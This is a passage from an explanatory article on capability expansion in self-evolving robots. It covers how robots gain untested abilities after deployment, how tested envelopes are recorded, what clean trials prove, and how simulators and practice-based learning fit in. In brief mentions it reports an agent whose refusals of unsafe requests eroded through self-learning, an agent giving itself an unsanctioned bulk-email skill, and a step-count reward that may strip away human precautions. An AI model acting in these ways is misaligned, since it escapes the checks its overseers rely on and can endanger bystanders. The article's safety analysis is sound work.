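# Capability expansion in self-evolving robots: how a robot's skills can outgrow the tests it passed

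## What a self-evolving robot is and what its safety tests cover

A self-evolving robot makes lasting changes to its own abilities, from its own experience, after deployment (once it has left its developers and started work). It might practise a movement until the movement succeeds, or store a routine that it has worked out. Most robots instead ship as a fixed version that engineers have trained and tested, and they stay the same until the next software release. The safety evidence comes from tests before shipment, so it describes the robot as it was then and can become out of date if the robot is self-evolving. One way this happens is capability expansion, in which the robot gains abilities that its assessors did not examine.

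### The parts of a learning robot

Suppose someone asks a home robot to put the spoons away. A perception module uses readings from cameras, touch sensors and joint sensors to estimate where the drawer, the spoons and the robot's own arms are. A planner breaks the request into steps, starting with opening the drawer. For each step, the robot can use a skill, which is a stored, reusable routine for one kind of action. Together, the robot's skills form its skill library. The policy, a learned program that turns what the robot senses into movements, then controls the motors.

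Engineers mostly train policies in one of two ways. They record a person steering the robot through a task and have the program copy the recordings, or they use reinforcement learning, in which the program tries variations and keeps those that score higher. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models, which build on a large pretrained model (the base model), take in camera images and a spoken or written instruction, and output movements. One such policy can do many jobs. *Robot.com Launches R-noid* (2026), a company announcement, describes a legless humanoid with nineteen deployable tasks. A single vision-language-action model covers packing, picking and folding, and the company adds a task by extending that model.

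Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, a survey from September, write the whole robot as a list of five parts:

$$s_\tau = (\pi_\tau, \Phi_\tau, \mathcal{M}_\tau, \mathcal{W}_\tau, \mathcal{B}_\tau)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\Phi$ is perception, $\mathcal{M}$ is memory, $\mathcal{W}$ is the planning workflow, and $\mathcal{B}$ is the body as the software represents it, including calibration and the state of sensors and motors. Memory holds the skill library, recorded experience, and the world model, which is a learned simulator that predicts the effects of an action. The subscript $\tau$ numbers the successive versions of the robot.

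Each part learns from something different. Perception can improve from unlabelled camera footage, the policy from scores and demonstrations, the planner from failures when the robot carries out a plan, and the body model from the robot's sense of its own joints. Changes can therefore occur in any of the five parts. The parts also depend on one another. For example, a new entry in the skill library may require a change in the policy that executes it.

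### Three criteria and two loops

Nguyen and colleagues count a learning robot as self-evolving only if the way it changes meets three criteria, which they adapted from *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025), a review of software agents. First, the change must come from experience, which can be the robot's own attempts, data it generated or human feedback, and must address something the robot could not do well. Second, the change must last. Third, it must be autonomous, meaning that the robot has some mechanism of its own for exploring, reflecting or reconfiguring itself.

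A self-evolving robot autonomously makes lasting changes to its own behaviour based on its experience. Walking around a chair in the hallway doesn't qualify, because the change is momentary. A release that engineers trained entirely in the laboratory changes the robot permanently, but not through the robot's experience. If a robot uploads recordings of its failures and waits for an engineer to retrain it, the change isn't autonomous.

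Nguyen and colleagues apply the autonomy criterion rather loosely. They call an update active when the robot initiates it and passive when only outside data and control trigger it, and they mark eight of their nine "self-learning" entries as passive. Their loose reading is probably more useful for judging safety tests, though, because changes to the robot make a test result out of date no matter who started them.

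Feng, Wang and Zhu (2026) define self-evolution more narrowly in *Self-evolving Embodied AI*. They call a system adaptive if it adjusts the parameters of a given model, and self-evolving only if it changes the system that produces the behaviour, such as how it organises memory or formulates tasks. Their full version also includes changes to the hardware, and they state that no existing system has achieved it. This definition is reasonable for a research goal but works less well as a safety criterion, because a robot could learn a dangerous new task through changes to its parameters alone.

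Acting and changing run on separate clocks. In the fast loop, which Nguyen and colleagues put at milliseconds to seconds, the robot reads its sensors $x_t$ and the policy chooses an action, $a_t = \pi_\tau(x_t)$. All five parts stay fixed meanwhile. The slow loop takes hours to months and produces the next version of the robot:

$$s_{\tau+1} = \mathcal{E}(s_\tau, e_\tau, \theta_\tau)$$

The experience gathered since the last change is $e_\tau$, and $\mathcal{E}$ is all the machinery that turns experience into change. The settings of that machinery, $\theta_\tau$, can also change, on an even slower schedule, so even the way the robot learns may differ from what its developers shipped. A frozen robot runs only the fast loop. It can still respond to a moved cup or a shove, but its program stays the same.

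Nguyen and colleagues also write down what the slow loop should aim for. In simplified notation, each version of the robot gets a score:

$$G = U - aD - bR$$

Each version of the robot scores $U$ for all the useful work it does, minus a penalty $D$ for changing faster than anyone can verify the changes and a penalty $R$ for losing abilities it already had. The weights $a$ and $b$ set how heavily those penalties count. The aim is to maximize the expected total score over the whole deployment, with a discount factor setting how much later versions count, while keeping every version within a safe set. A new ability raises $U$ in the same way as a more reliable old one. Only $D$ and the safe set could hold back an untested ability, and the safe set can do so only if someone has defined it with such abilities in mind.

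### The tested envelope

The tested envelope is the set of tasks, settings, tools and hardware for which someone assessed a robot's safety before deployment. For a home robot, it might be folding towels, collecting toys and loading a dishwasher in furnished rooms with level floors, using the two grippers fitted at the factory. A claim that the robot is safe applies only to that combination. A robot holding a knife is outside the envelope, even if its task sounds familiar.

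An envelope records what the assessors have evidence for, and a robot may be able to do much more from its first day. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Safety in Embodied AI*, a survey of more than 500 papers, that general-purpose robot models may have capabilities their designers did not anticipate, and that the range of possible behaviours is too large to test exhaustively. Makers sometimes advertise this breadth, as 1X does when it invites people to ask its home humanoid, NEO, for anything and watch it attempt the task. Even a robot that never changed after testing could, if sold on those terms, leave its tested envelope at the first unusual request. Its owner would have found an existing ability that the tests missed. The difference between an existing ability and a new one matters when someone has to work out afterwards whether the tests were too narrow or the robot changed.

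Li and colleagues mention pre-certified boundaries, which confine a system to a safe range and require a person's approval before it leaves that range. Someone has to build such a boundary into the machine, because a written limit alone does not restrain a robot. According to Nguyen and colleagues, existing robot-safety standards assume behaviour that is fixed and certified before deployment, and they provide no clear way to recertify a machine whose behaviour changes later.

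### Capability expansion and three things that resemble it

Take the home robot above, some months after delivery. Its owner notices that it behaves differently, which could mean any of four things.

A self-evolving robot may become more reliable at a task it was tested on. For example, a robot that folded eight towels out of ten properly on delivery might now manage nineteen out of twenty. This improvement stays within the range the tests covered, so the old tests mostly still apply. But practice can also change how fast the robot moves. Nguyen and colleagues describe HIL-SERL, a method for training robot arms on real hardware with human corrections. The resulting policies completed tasks 1.8 times faster than policies trained to imitate the same amount of human data. If the towel-folding robot's arms also move faster now, any measurement of how hard they hit a bystander needs to be repeated.

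The robot may learn to do something nobody tested, such as opening the oven and lifting out a baking tray. This is capability expansion, whether or not the owner is pleased or anyone is injured.

A self-evolving robot may lose old abilities as it learns new ones. After weeks of learning kitchen jobs, for example, it might drop glasses that it used to load into the dishwasher without trouble. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it remains common even in systems designed to prevent it. Nguyen and colleagues report that SkillsCrafter, which stores each skill in a separate small add-on to a frozen model, still showed 16.0% forgetting across 18 manipulation skills, compared with 20.8% for its strongest competitor. They argue that some forgetting is necessary, for instance of an outdated calibration. But an update might improve average performance while removing a rarely used behaviour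 on which safety depends.

A robot may also fail because its setting is new. For example, a family moves to a home where the kitchen drawers open with a push, and the robot still tries to pull them. The robot is the same but its surroundings have changed, which the literature calls distribution shift. In September 2026, the robot company Figure tested its humanoid in 30 homes that it had excluded from training. The robot had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds, using a fixed version of the software for each task. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* reports a success rate of 56%, which comes from the company and has not been independently reviewed. That is far from dependable, but the rate alone doesn't show how many of the failures were due to the unfamiliar homes and how many would have happened anywhere.

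The usual checks catch three of these four cases. Rerunning the original tests will reveal improvement and forgetting, and trying the robot in the new kitchen will reveal the trouble with the drawers. Neither check will reveal the robot's new ability with the oven, because the original tests contain no item for a task that nobody had in mind. A robot can therefore score perfectly on every test it once passed, even after acquiring an ability that would have worried its assessors.

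In practice the cases also overlap, because failure in a new setting often triggers the learning. Nguyen and colleagues describe TTT-Parkour, a system in which a humanoid scans unfamiliar terrain, rebuilds it in simulation and retrains its policy there, in less than ten minutes. Robots that had failed on wedges, stakes and narrow beams then crossed them. If the original tests covered only level floors, the failure in a new setting has led to capability expansion, since the robot can now reach places where nobody assessed it.

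Some systems distinguish new skills from old ones themselves. LOTUS, which builds a skill library from human demonstrations, cuts each demonstration into segments and compares them with the skills it already has. If a segment closely matches an existing skill, LOTUS refines that skill; otherwise it creates a new one. An assessor could use the creation of a new skill as a first alert. But LOTUS compares segments by how similar they look to a vision model, so it may miss differences in danger, such as whether a pan being lifted holds cold or boiling water.

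### Where the risk category comes from

Li and colleagues named the risk in their May 2026 survey. In a short passage on self-evolving agents they list two dangers side by side. One is misalignment, meaning that a system's goals or safeguards drift away from what people intended. The other is capability expansion, which they describe as acquiring capabilities beyond the original design scope. (They also use the phrase more broadly, for each layer of function that designers add to a robot, from perception up to tool use. That sense concerns how engineers build robots and has nothing to do with change after deployment.)

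Li and colleagues use different kinds of evidence for the two dangers. For misalignment, they draw on tests of software agents. In one such study, *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), a coding agent's refusal rate for unsafe requests fell by 45% after several rounds of learning from its own memory. For capability expansion, they rely mainly on a single robot experiment, *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (2025), in which robots learned manipulation skills beyond their training data through practice. They also cite a review of safe continual learning, which identifies a tension between adapting and keeping to constraints.

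One experiment shows that capability expansion can happen, but gives little evidence of how often it happens or how much harm results. There is also a gap between the definition and the evidence, because skills beyond the training data are not necessarily beyond the design scope, and neither is the same as being beyond what the safety tests covered. Proposed remedies are even scarcer. In their summary table, Li and colleagues list six defences for self-evolving systems and put them all under alignment.

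Similar ideas appear in work on software agents. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* had already warned of unsafe tools that agents create for themselves. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses the term "capability creep" and gives the example of a customer service agent that writes itself a skill for sending bulk email. Nobody has tampered with that agent, and its goals may be sound, but it can now do something its designers never intended. Capability expansion should therefore be treated separately from misalignment, because a robot that does what its owner asks can still do it with an ability that nobody checked.

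### How many robots at work keep learning

Manufacturers' statements from 2026 include no count of robots that learn after delivery, but they give a rough sense of scale. The International Federation of Robotics put the number of industrial robots in operation in 2025 at five million, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. That figure doesn't separate out robots that run recent AI models. There are far fewer humanoids. Unitree, the largest maker, shipped just over 5,500 of them in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). In February 2026, it expected to ship between 10,000 and 20,000 that year, TechNode (2026) reported.

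Even among humanoids, learning after deployment seems to be uncommon. Nguyen and colleagues describe most current systems as frozen after deployment. In August, Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, said the company's robots must be retrained for every new task (Fortune, 2026). Unitree is developing a self-improvement system called Rehearsal, in which AI would write robot code and simulations while people give feedback and assess performance, according to TechRadar's *'The beginning of The Matrix'* (2026). That would mainly automate the work of Unitree's engineers. It is unclear from this description whether a robot already in a customer's building would change between releases.

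1X makes the strongest claim, saying in a January press release that its world model enables NEO to collect its own data and "master new capabilities autonomously" (1X, 2026). The release also describes opening the door to robots that teach themselves, which reads more like an ambition than a report of what customers' robots do. 1X says NEO will arrive with basic autonomy, and owners can book a remote human expert to supervise harder tasks. The learning also seems to be largely centralised. The Rundown Robotics, a newsletter, describes NEO's video going back to a shared model, which then distributes learned behaviours to all the robots.

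The great majority of robots at work in 2026 probably do not change between software releases, though this is an inference from a handful of company statements. An assessor is most likely to meet a self-evolving robot whose maker collects experience from the whole fleet and uses it to send out updates. Such a robot may work in a kitchen unchanged for weeks and then gain several abilities overnight.

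## Recording what was tested before the robot is deployed

An owner whose robot gains several abilities overnight can find out which of them anyone tested only if the assessors left a usable record. The simplest usable form is a list of entries. Each entry names a task, a setting, the objects and tools involved, the hardware, and the software version. It also carries a hazard analysis, which sets out what could go wrong and who could get hurt, and two measured rates: how often the robot failed at the task, and how often something unsafe happened. In symbols, with the letters in the same order:

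$$e_i = (T_i, S_i, O_i, H_i, V_i;\ h_i, f_i, u_i)$$

The tested envelope $E$ is the set of all such entries. Let $C_\tau$ stand for everything that version $\tau$ of the robot can do, with each ability described by its task, setting, objects and tools, and hardware. The abilities with no entry are then

$$N_\tau = \{c \in C_\tau : \text{no entry in } E \text{ matches } c\}$$

Capability expansion is growth in $N_\tau$ after deployment.

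The matching ignores the software version because otherwise every routine software patch would count as capability expansion. If an ability has no matching entry, nobody has assessed its hazards. When the entry comes from an older version, assessors have already considered the hazards, and only the measured rates are in doubt.

The hard part is deciding how broad each entry should be. "Handles supplies" would match almost anything, while an entry for one brand of glove box would put the robot outside its envelope whenever the hospital changed supplier. Task names are a poor guide. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, points out that tasks with different names often need the same movements, whereas a slightly more slippery object may require the robot to control its arm very differently. A reasonable rule is to put two objects in one entry only if the same things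 can go wrong with both.

### An entry for a hospital robot

Take a one-armed robot on wheels that works in a hospital supply room. It fetches boxes, opens drawers, restocks shelves and fills carts for the wards, and its assessors have approved 20 skills. One of the entries might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Task | Take a box of gloves from a shelf and put it in a ward cart |
| Setting | Main supply room, level floor, lights on, at most one person present |
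| Objects and tools | Sealed cardboard boxes up to 1 kg, no tools |
| Hardware | One arm, factory two-finger gripper, wheeled base |
| Software version | 1.0 |
| Hazard analysis | Box falls on a foot; arm hits a person reaching for the same shelf; cart rolls away |
| Failures | 9 in 300 trials |
| Unsafe events | 0 in 300 trials |

Failures and unsafe events need separate counts because either can occur without the other. The robot might give up on a crushed box without harming anyone, or deliver the box after shoving a nurse's arm aside. *Physical AI* recommends that the robot fail the safety assessment if a critical violation is confirmed, even if it completed the task, and that the result go to review if evidence on a critical point is missing.

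The monograph's template for a test record has eight fields. It includes several things that the table above leaves out, such as the range of starting positions, the time and retries allowed, and the protective functions that were running. The protective functions matter a great deal because they can affect the results. Suppose a safety filter (a program that changes a commanded movement when it would break a physical limit) slowed the arm in 12 of the 300 trials. The clean record would then show how the policy and the filter performed together, and nobody would know what the policy would have done in those 12 trials without the filter. *Physical AI* also recommends that the release record state the remaining risk and what the assessors did not test.

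### Comparison with automated vehicles

Automated vehicles already have something similar. In its standard J3016, the engineering standards body SAE International defines a driving system's operational design domain as the conditions in which the system is meant to function, such as road type, weather, time of day and speed. A motorway system might be limited to divided roads in dry daylight. If snow starts to fall, the vehicle is outside its domain, and either a person must take over or the vehicle must bring itself to a safe stop, depending on its level of automation.

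A vehicle's domain can reasonably concentrate on conditions because the task is always driving. But the supply-room robot can leave its envelope without any change in conditions, for example by picking up a scalpel in the right room, on the right floor and under the right lights. A domain written in the vehicle style would therefore fill in an entry's setting field and leave most of the other fields blank.

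The tested envelope also differs from an operational design domain because it is a record of evidence. An operational design domain describes where engineers intend a system to work, and they still have to produce evidence that it does. A manufacturer therefore can't enlarge the tested envelope by declaring a wider one. It is also harder for a robot than for a car to detect when it is outside its limits. A car can compare its position with a map and detect rain through its wipers, whereas a robot would have to recognise what kind of job it is doing and whether the object in its gripper is on the list of tested objects.

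### What a run of clean trials proves

Suppose that every trial of a skill has the same probability $p$ of an unsafe event, and that the trials are independent of one another. The chance of $n$ clean trials in a row is $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ were large, a long clean run would be surprising. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a run this clean would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

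*Physical AI* gives the same formula for trials without incidents. Taking logarithms turns it into something one can do in one's head. The left side becomes $n\ln(1-p)$, which for small $p$ is close to $-np$, and $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly $-3$. So

$$p_{\text{upper}} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 300 clean trials, the statistical rule of three gives an upper limit of 1% on the unsafe rate, and the exact formula gives 0.994%, so the trials support the claim that the rate is under 1%. The true rate could be far lower, but 300 trials are too few to show it.

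Testing each of the hospital robot's 20 skills 300 times takes 6,000 trials, or 200 robot-hours at two minutes per trial. This assumes that no unsafe events occur. A single unsafe event in 300 trials raises the bound for that skill to about 1.6%. To tolerate one event and still claim under 1%, the assessors would have needed to plan for about 473 trials per skill.

Confidence that all 20 bounds hold is also lower than confidence in any one of them. If every skill had an unsafe rate of exactly 1%, each would have a 4.9% chance of completing 300 clean trials, and there would be about a 63% chance that at least one skill did so. For 95% confidence in all 20 bounds at once, the assessors would need roughly 600 clean trials per skill, which doubles the testing time to 400 robot-hours.

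Whether 1% is good enough depends on the harm. A robot that uses its skills 200 times a day could have almost two unsafe events a day and still be within the bound. That may be tolerable if it drops a box of gloves, but not if its arm hits someone in the face. To support a rate under 1 in 10,000, each skill would need 30,000 clean trials. Testing all 20 skills would take 20,000 robot-hours, or more than two years for one robot running day and night. Trials alone therefore can't show that serious injuries will be rare enough. Assessors also need physical arguments, for instance that the arm is too slow and too light to break a bone.

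### Why the bound lapses after a change

The calculation is valid only if $p$ stays constant. A changed policy has its own $p$, and the 300 earlier trials tested the old policy, which the robot no longer runs.

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute LBM team, 2025) gives an example of how far $p$ can move. The team trained one large policy on many tasks and then fine-tuned copies of it on single tasks, which usually improved performance. But in a simulated task of turning a cup upside down, fine-tuning made the policy substantially worse, with a success rate of 33.5%. In 89 of 200 attempts, the robot never left its starting pose. The freezing disappeared when the researchers altered the test conditions, so anyone who tested the policy only under those conditions would have missed it.

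The bound may no longer hold in a new setting, even if the software stays the same. The Toyota team's policies succeeded less often on most tasks in unfamiliar conditions. If the hospital moves its supplies to a room with glass-fronted cabinets and a narrower aisle, the robot will face situations that differ from those in the trials. According to *Physical AI*, wear, new payloads and repaired components may also invalidate a release record.

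Even after a small patch, the 95% figure no longer follows from the 6,000 earlier trials alone. Someone has to argue separately that the patch didn't raise $p$. The old trials are still a reason to expect good behaviour, and choosing which ones to repeat is part of approving an update.

Even without any change, 300 trials may provide less evidence than 300 independent trials would. If the testers used 30 different boxes ten times each, and whether something went wrong depended entirely on the box, they would have only 30 independent trials, and the bound would be 9.5%.

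### How developers evaluate robot policies

Most published robot evaluations are much smaller than this, partly because researchers usually run them to find out which of several policies is best, while an assessor wants to know how often one particular policy goes wrong.

The Toyota team's evaluation was among the most careful of 2025. It included 1,800 trials on real robots, with 50 for each combination of task, policy and condition, and usually 200 per combination in simulation. The person running a real trial didn't know which policy was in control. The policies ran in random order from the same starting arrangement, which the tester restored by matching the objects to a translucent picture laid over the camera view. The team made the tasks hard enough to aim for success rates of around 50%, where differences between policies are easiest to detect. Even if a policy had succeeded in all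 50 trials of a task, the upper bound on its failure rate would have been 5.8%.

The team also had a second group of people check the scoring of about 27% of nearly 2,700 trials, and they found a discrepancy of 2.31% in the recorded successes. An error of that size hardly matters when two policies differ by 20 percentage points. A similar error in recording unsafe events would make the hospital assessors' result unreliable, because they are trying to rule out a rate of 1%.

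Laboratories have tried to get more real trials by sharing the work. *RoboArena* (2025) ranks policies using pairwise comparisons from a decentralised network of evaluators, who choose their own tasks and so cover a wider range than a fixed list would. *X2Real* (2026) notes that the number of available robots and test environments still limits evaluation on real hardware. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes a method that picks the most informative test to run next, which typically saves 20 to 40 trials out of 100. However, a safety assessor can't apply the rule of three directly to trials chosen this way, because they are no longer a random sample of the robot's work.

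*ScaleEvals* (Sandhu, Sick and colleagues, 2026) automated most of the process. One vision-language model looks at the objects on a table and writes a task with a scoring list. The robot tries the task, a second model grades the video, and the next task starts with the objects wherever the robot left them. Each station ran 23 trials an hour, compared with 14.8 by hand, and human work fell from four hours per 100 trials to five minutes. At those rates, the hospital robot's 6,000 trials would take about 260 station-hours and five hours of human work, though tasks in a supply room may well take longer than tasks on a table.

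Across five policies, the automated ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with scores from separate human-run tests. (A correlation of 1 means that the points lie on a straight line.) The success rates differed much more, with the best policy succeeding in 13.1% of automated trials and 31.6% of human-run ones, and another in 0.6% and 12.5%. The two sets of tests used different tasks, so the rates were not expected to match, but the gap means that an assessor could use such a system to rank policies and not to estimate their failure rates. The automatic grader also tended to give too much credit. Human graders agreed with only about two-thirds of the steps it credited to the robot. Sandhu and colleagues present the method as a way to screen policies before controlled human evaluation, which seems the right use for it.

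### Testing in simulators and world models

A simulated trial needs no robot and can't hurt anyone. Engineers can write the simulator by hand or use a world model, which generates video of what would follow from the policy's actions. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a world-model test of six policies, with 90 recorded sessions each. A language model judged the generated videos, and the predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.983 with the real ones.

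That is impressive, and it would be easy to read too much into it. Correlation is blind to a constant error: if a world model added ten points to every policy's success rate, the correlation would still be perfect. *DreamTrue* (2026) shows this happening in milder form. The existing world models it examined followed the line

$$y = 0.919x + 0.087$$

where $x$ is the true success rate and $y$ the predicted one. A policy that never succeeded would get a score of nearly 9%, because the world models generated successful endings for grasps that had failed. The DreamTrue model cut the average error from 12.92 to 7.08 percentage points. The truth in this comparison came from a conventional simulator, so the error against real robots could be different. An error of seven points is in any case far too large for checking a bound of 1%.

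*Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) also found, in a comparison with real robots, that both world models it tested made tasks look easier than they were. It used only five real attempts per task and policy, and a policy that succeeds in all five could still have a failure rate of 45%. Simulators can also make tasks look harder than they are. In the Toyota team's tests, real robots did better than simulated ones on two tasks. For one of them, turning a mug upright, applying the simulator's time limit to the real trials accounted for the gap. The team had no explanation for the other.

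A world model's reliability also depends on the task. In *Physical Canvas* (2026), adding a training signal about the state of the scene raised the average correlation with real results across four tasks from 0.602 to 0.885, but most of the gain came from two of them, handling a test tube and handling blocks. *WorldFailBench* (2026) compared six world models on a humanoid sweeping up trash and collecting clothes, and found that accuracy on one task didn't carry over evenly to the other. So the supply-room assessors couldn't validate a world model on boxes and then rely on it for drawers.

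The measures researchers choose are also poorly matched to safety work. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) says that a good evaluator should preserve the ranking of policies, their success rates and their risk profile, but it defines a key measure of agreement as the correlation between rankings. A world model could score very well on that measure without ever having predicted an injury. It makes sense to search for failures cheaply in simulation and then repeat the worrying ones on the real robot. A simulated run without failures shouldn't be recorded in the envelope as if it were a physical one.

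All of these methods also score a fixed version of a policy. Nguyen and colleagues argue that evaluation should cover a robot's successive versions, and found no benchmark designed for self-evolving humanoids.

### Abilities that nobody tested

$N_\tau$ is unlikely to be empty even at delivery. A vision-language-action model learns from far more tasks than anyone measures, and it will attempt an instruction whether or not a tester has tried it. The Toyota team trained its policy on its own data from more than 500 tasks, plus public recordings. The team reports success rates for 16 of the training tasks, three of which it also tested on real robots. Before any fine-tuning, the policy had some success on all 16 under normal conditions. It very probably had some ability at many of the other several hundred tasks too, but none of those has a measured success rate.

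Assessors sometimes assume that a robot lacks an ability without testing it. In *ScaleEvals*, the model that writes the tasks is forbidden to include actions such as cutting, pouring, throwing, folding and pressing buttons, on the grounds that the robot physically can't do them. Because the model never sets such tasks, no trial can prove that assumption wrong. Yet the same instructions encourage tilting and tipping, and tipping a full cup is pouring. An assessor should record the forbidden actions as untested rather than impossible, even if excluding them is useful for comparing policies.

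It makes sense for the envelope to count anything the robot will attempt as an ability, even if it rarely succeeds. A robot that lifts a kettle of hot water in only one of eight attempts is probably more dangerous than one that lifts it every time. A performance threshold would leave out the abilities the robot performs worst, which may be the most hazardous.

Results on tested tasks give some information about untested ones. Sandhu and colleagues used scores for particular actions, skills and objects to predict how three policies would rank on ten new instructions, and got the exact order right for nine of them. They did not predict how often a policy would fail or which objects it would knock over. Prediction is harder when a robot combines skills, because the number of possible sequences grows much faster than the number of skills.

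Suppose a nurse asks the supply-room robot to open a bottle of disinfectant, and it does. The test record has no entry for this task, so the assessors have to treat the skill as unassessed whether the robot learned it on the job or could always do it, but they will still want to know which. *Physical AI* cautions that success on a task an evaluator has never tried may only reveal an existing ability. It reserves the term "persistent capability expansion" for a retained change that lets the robot meet a stated standard it previously couldn't, with the same computing power, human help and safety limits. A robot that opens the bottle with skills it already had is transferring them, and one that works out a method and then forgets it has adapted only temporarily.

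The assessors can check this only if they kept a working copy of the software they approved. They can then load version 1.0 onto the same hardware and give the robot the same bottle and the same instruction. They should make many attempts, because a robot that succeeds one time in eight has about a 26% chance of failing ten times in a row.

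## Skills gained by practice

If version 1.0 of the supply-room robot can't open the disinfectant bottle and the current version can, the robot may have changed its own policy by practising after deployment. It would have used reinforcement learning to favour the movements that scored higher.

The difficult part of practice on a real robot is scoring each attempt. A simulator stores the exact position of every object, so a few lines of code can check whether a task is complete. A real robot has only its cameras and other sensors, so engineers have often had to write a scoring rule for each task and install equipment to measure the result. This limited practice to tasks someone had prepared. If a robot can score its own attempts at any task a person can describe, it can also practise tasks that nobody has prepared for it or tested it on.

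### Counting the steps left to success

In *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025) built a robot that scores itself this way. Li and colleagues rely mainly on this experiment for capability expansion. Ghasemipour and Wahid's team started with PaLI, a 3-billion-parameter model that takes in images and text and outputs text, and trained it in two stages.

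In the first stage, the model learns from recordings of people steering the robot. Each training example contains a camera image $o_t$, the person's action $a_t$, and a goal $g$ that the person reached later in the recording, at time $t'$. The model learns to predict two things, each with its own loss:

$$L_{\text{imitation}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(a_t \mid o_t, g)\big]$$

$$L_{\text{steps}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(t'-t \mid o_t, g)\big]$$

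The imitation loss is small when the model gives a high probability to what the person did. The steps loss is small when the model correctly predicts how many time steps remained before the person reached the goal. The recordings already contain that number, so nobody has to label anything.

The second stage is practice. Let $d(o,g)$ be the average number of remaining steps that the model predicts from image $o$. The reward for an action is the fall in that number, and the success detector (the program that decides whether an attempt worked) checks whether the number is close to zero:

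$$r_t = d(o_t,g) - d(o_{t+1},g)$$

$$\text{success}(o,g) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } d(o,g) \le s\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The threshold $s$ is a very small number of steps. If the robot is pushing a block and the prediction falls from 30 steps to 27, the action gets a reward of 3. If the block slips away and the prediction rises to 41, the reward is −11. The robot therefore gets feedback throughout an attempt, even one that fails.

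An attempt ends when the detector signals success, time runs out, or a human operator stops it. The software then adds up the rewards that followed each action:

$$R_t = \sum_{i \ge t} \gamma^{\,i-t} r_i, \qquad \gamma = 0.9$$

With this discount, a reward ten steps later counts about a third as much as an immediate one. Each update makes actions with a positive total more likely and actions with a negative total less likely. After 16 updates, the software discards the data and the robot collects new attempts with the updated policy. A frozen copy of the first-stage model does all the scoring, so practice doesn't change how attempts are scored.

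Ghasemipour and colleagues also work out what this reward favours. The prediction $d$ is roughly the time a human demonstrator would need from the current position. With $V = -d$, the reward splits into two parts:

$$r_t = (1-\gamma)V(o_{t+1}) + \big[\gamma V(o_{t+1}) - V(o_t)\big]$$

The bracketed part is a standard form of reward shaping, which speeds up learning without changing which behaviour is best. The remaining term is highest in situations where the demonstrators would soon have finished the task. Practice therefore tends to keep the robot near situations the demonstrators handled well, which probably limits how far it strays.

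But the reward also favours speed. In a toy navigation problem, all the demonstrations passed through five waypoints before heading for the goal, and practice quickly produced paths close to the shortest ones. Human demonstrators sometimes make a detour for a reason, such as keeping a heavy box away from someone's head. A reward based only on the number of steps remaining penalises that detour because it takes longer. The experiments on real robots include no reported case of practice removing a precaution, but they weren't designed to look for one.

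### What twenty hours of practice achieved

The real robots were LanguageTable stations, in which an arm that can move only in two dimensions slides objects around a tabletop. The robots practised pushing one named block to another, a type of task that made up about half of the instructions in the human recordings. Three or four stations ran at once for about 20 hours over five days, all feeding data to the same policy. One person watched them all, put back blocks that had fallen off, and shuffled the blocks every few minutes, but did not score the robots.

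Practice raised the success rate from about 62% to about 87% while adding only about 3% to the number of block-to-block episodes. Quadrupling the demonstrations used in the first stage, from 20% to 80% of the available recordings, had barely changed the starting rate.

The team also tried a harder task in simulation, in which one arm holds a socket and the other inserts a peg. A policy trained on 5,000 demonstrations and 2,500 practice episodes did better than one trained on 10,000 demonstrations. The researchers built a physical copy of the task but ran out of time to finish the practice experiment, so their results on real robots cover only pushing.

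How well the robot learned also depended on the scoring model. In simulation, the team replaced this model with a version whose image and language parts had never been trained together. Policies that practised with the replacement performed worse, even when it had been trained on four times as many demonstrations. A manufacturer that replaces the base model may therefore change what its robots learn from practice, even if the policy is identical on the day of the switch.

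### How new was the new skill?

The team tested whether practice could produce a new skill by replacing the blocks on the table with an artificial banana and asking the robot to push it to one of nine places. The robot recordings contained no bananas and no tables without blocks. A banana is also harder to push, because it spins if the arm pushes it in the wrong place. After about eight hours of practice on two stations, the success rate rose from about 63% to 85%, and the robot had learned to push the banana at its middle or tips.

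Ghasemipour and colleagues describe skills gained by practice as generalising far beyond the demonstrated tasks, but the gap seems smaller than that. The robot used the same arm, table and sliding movements as in the demonstrations, and the recordings already included instructions such as moving a block to the centre of the board. Only the shape of the object and where to push it were new.

The robot also succeeded 63% of the time before it had practised with the banana. If the envelope includes anything a robot will attempt, pushing a banana was already an untested ability, and $N_\tau$ didn't grow. If the assessors instead require an 80% success rate, practice took the robot past that threshold, and *Physical AI*'s definition of persistent capability expansion could apply. The main robot experiment behind the risk category is therefore a borderline example of it. The experiment is better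 evidence that a learned scoring system can work on an object absent from its robot data, which a robot would need to teach itself skills less like those it has already learned.

The paper's appendix reports that practice on block-to-block tasks also seemed to improve the robot's performance on the other LanguageTable tasks, but gives no figures. If so, practising one skill can change the measured success rates for skills the robot never practised, and some of those rates could fall.

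The team also used a separate model to generate practice instructions for the robot based on what was on the table. Success rates rose, but the researchers left the results out of their main findings because some operators had set up the stations incorrectly. When a model chooses the tasks instead of a person, an assessor can't get a complete list of them in advance.

### Reliability and new scope in later work

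Most later results on real robots show greater reliability at tasks that people had already demonstrated. *Learning from Failure* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that a failed attempt doesn't show what would have worked. Its method, Dynamics-Guided Action Correction, matches a moment from a failed attempt with a similar-looking moment, at about the same stage of progress, from a successful one. It then uses the moment from the successful attempt to generate several alternative movements. A world model predicts the result of each movement, a value model estimates how close each result is to success, and the highest-rated movement becomes a training example.

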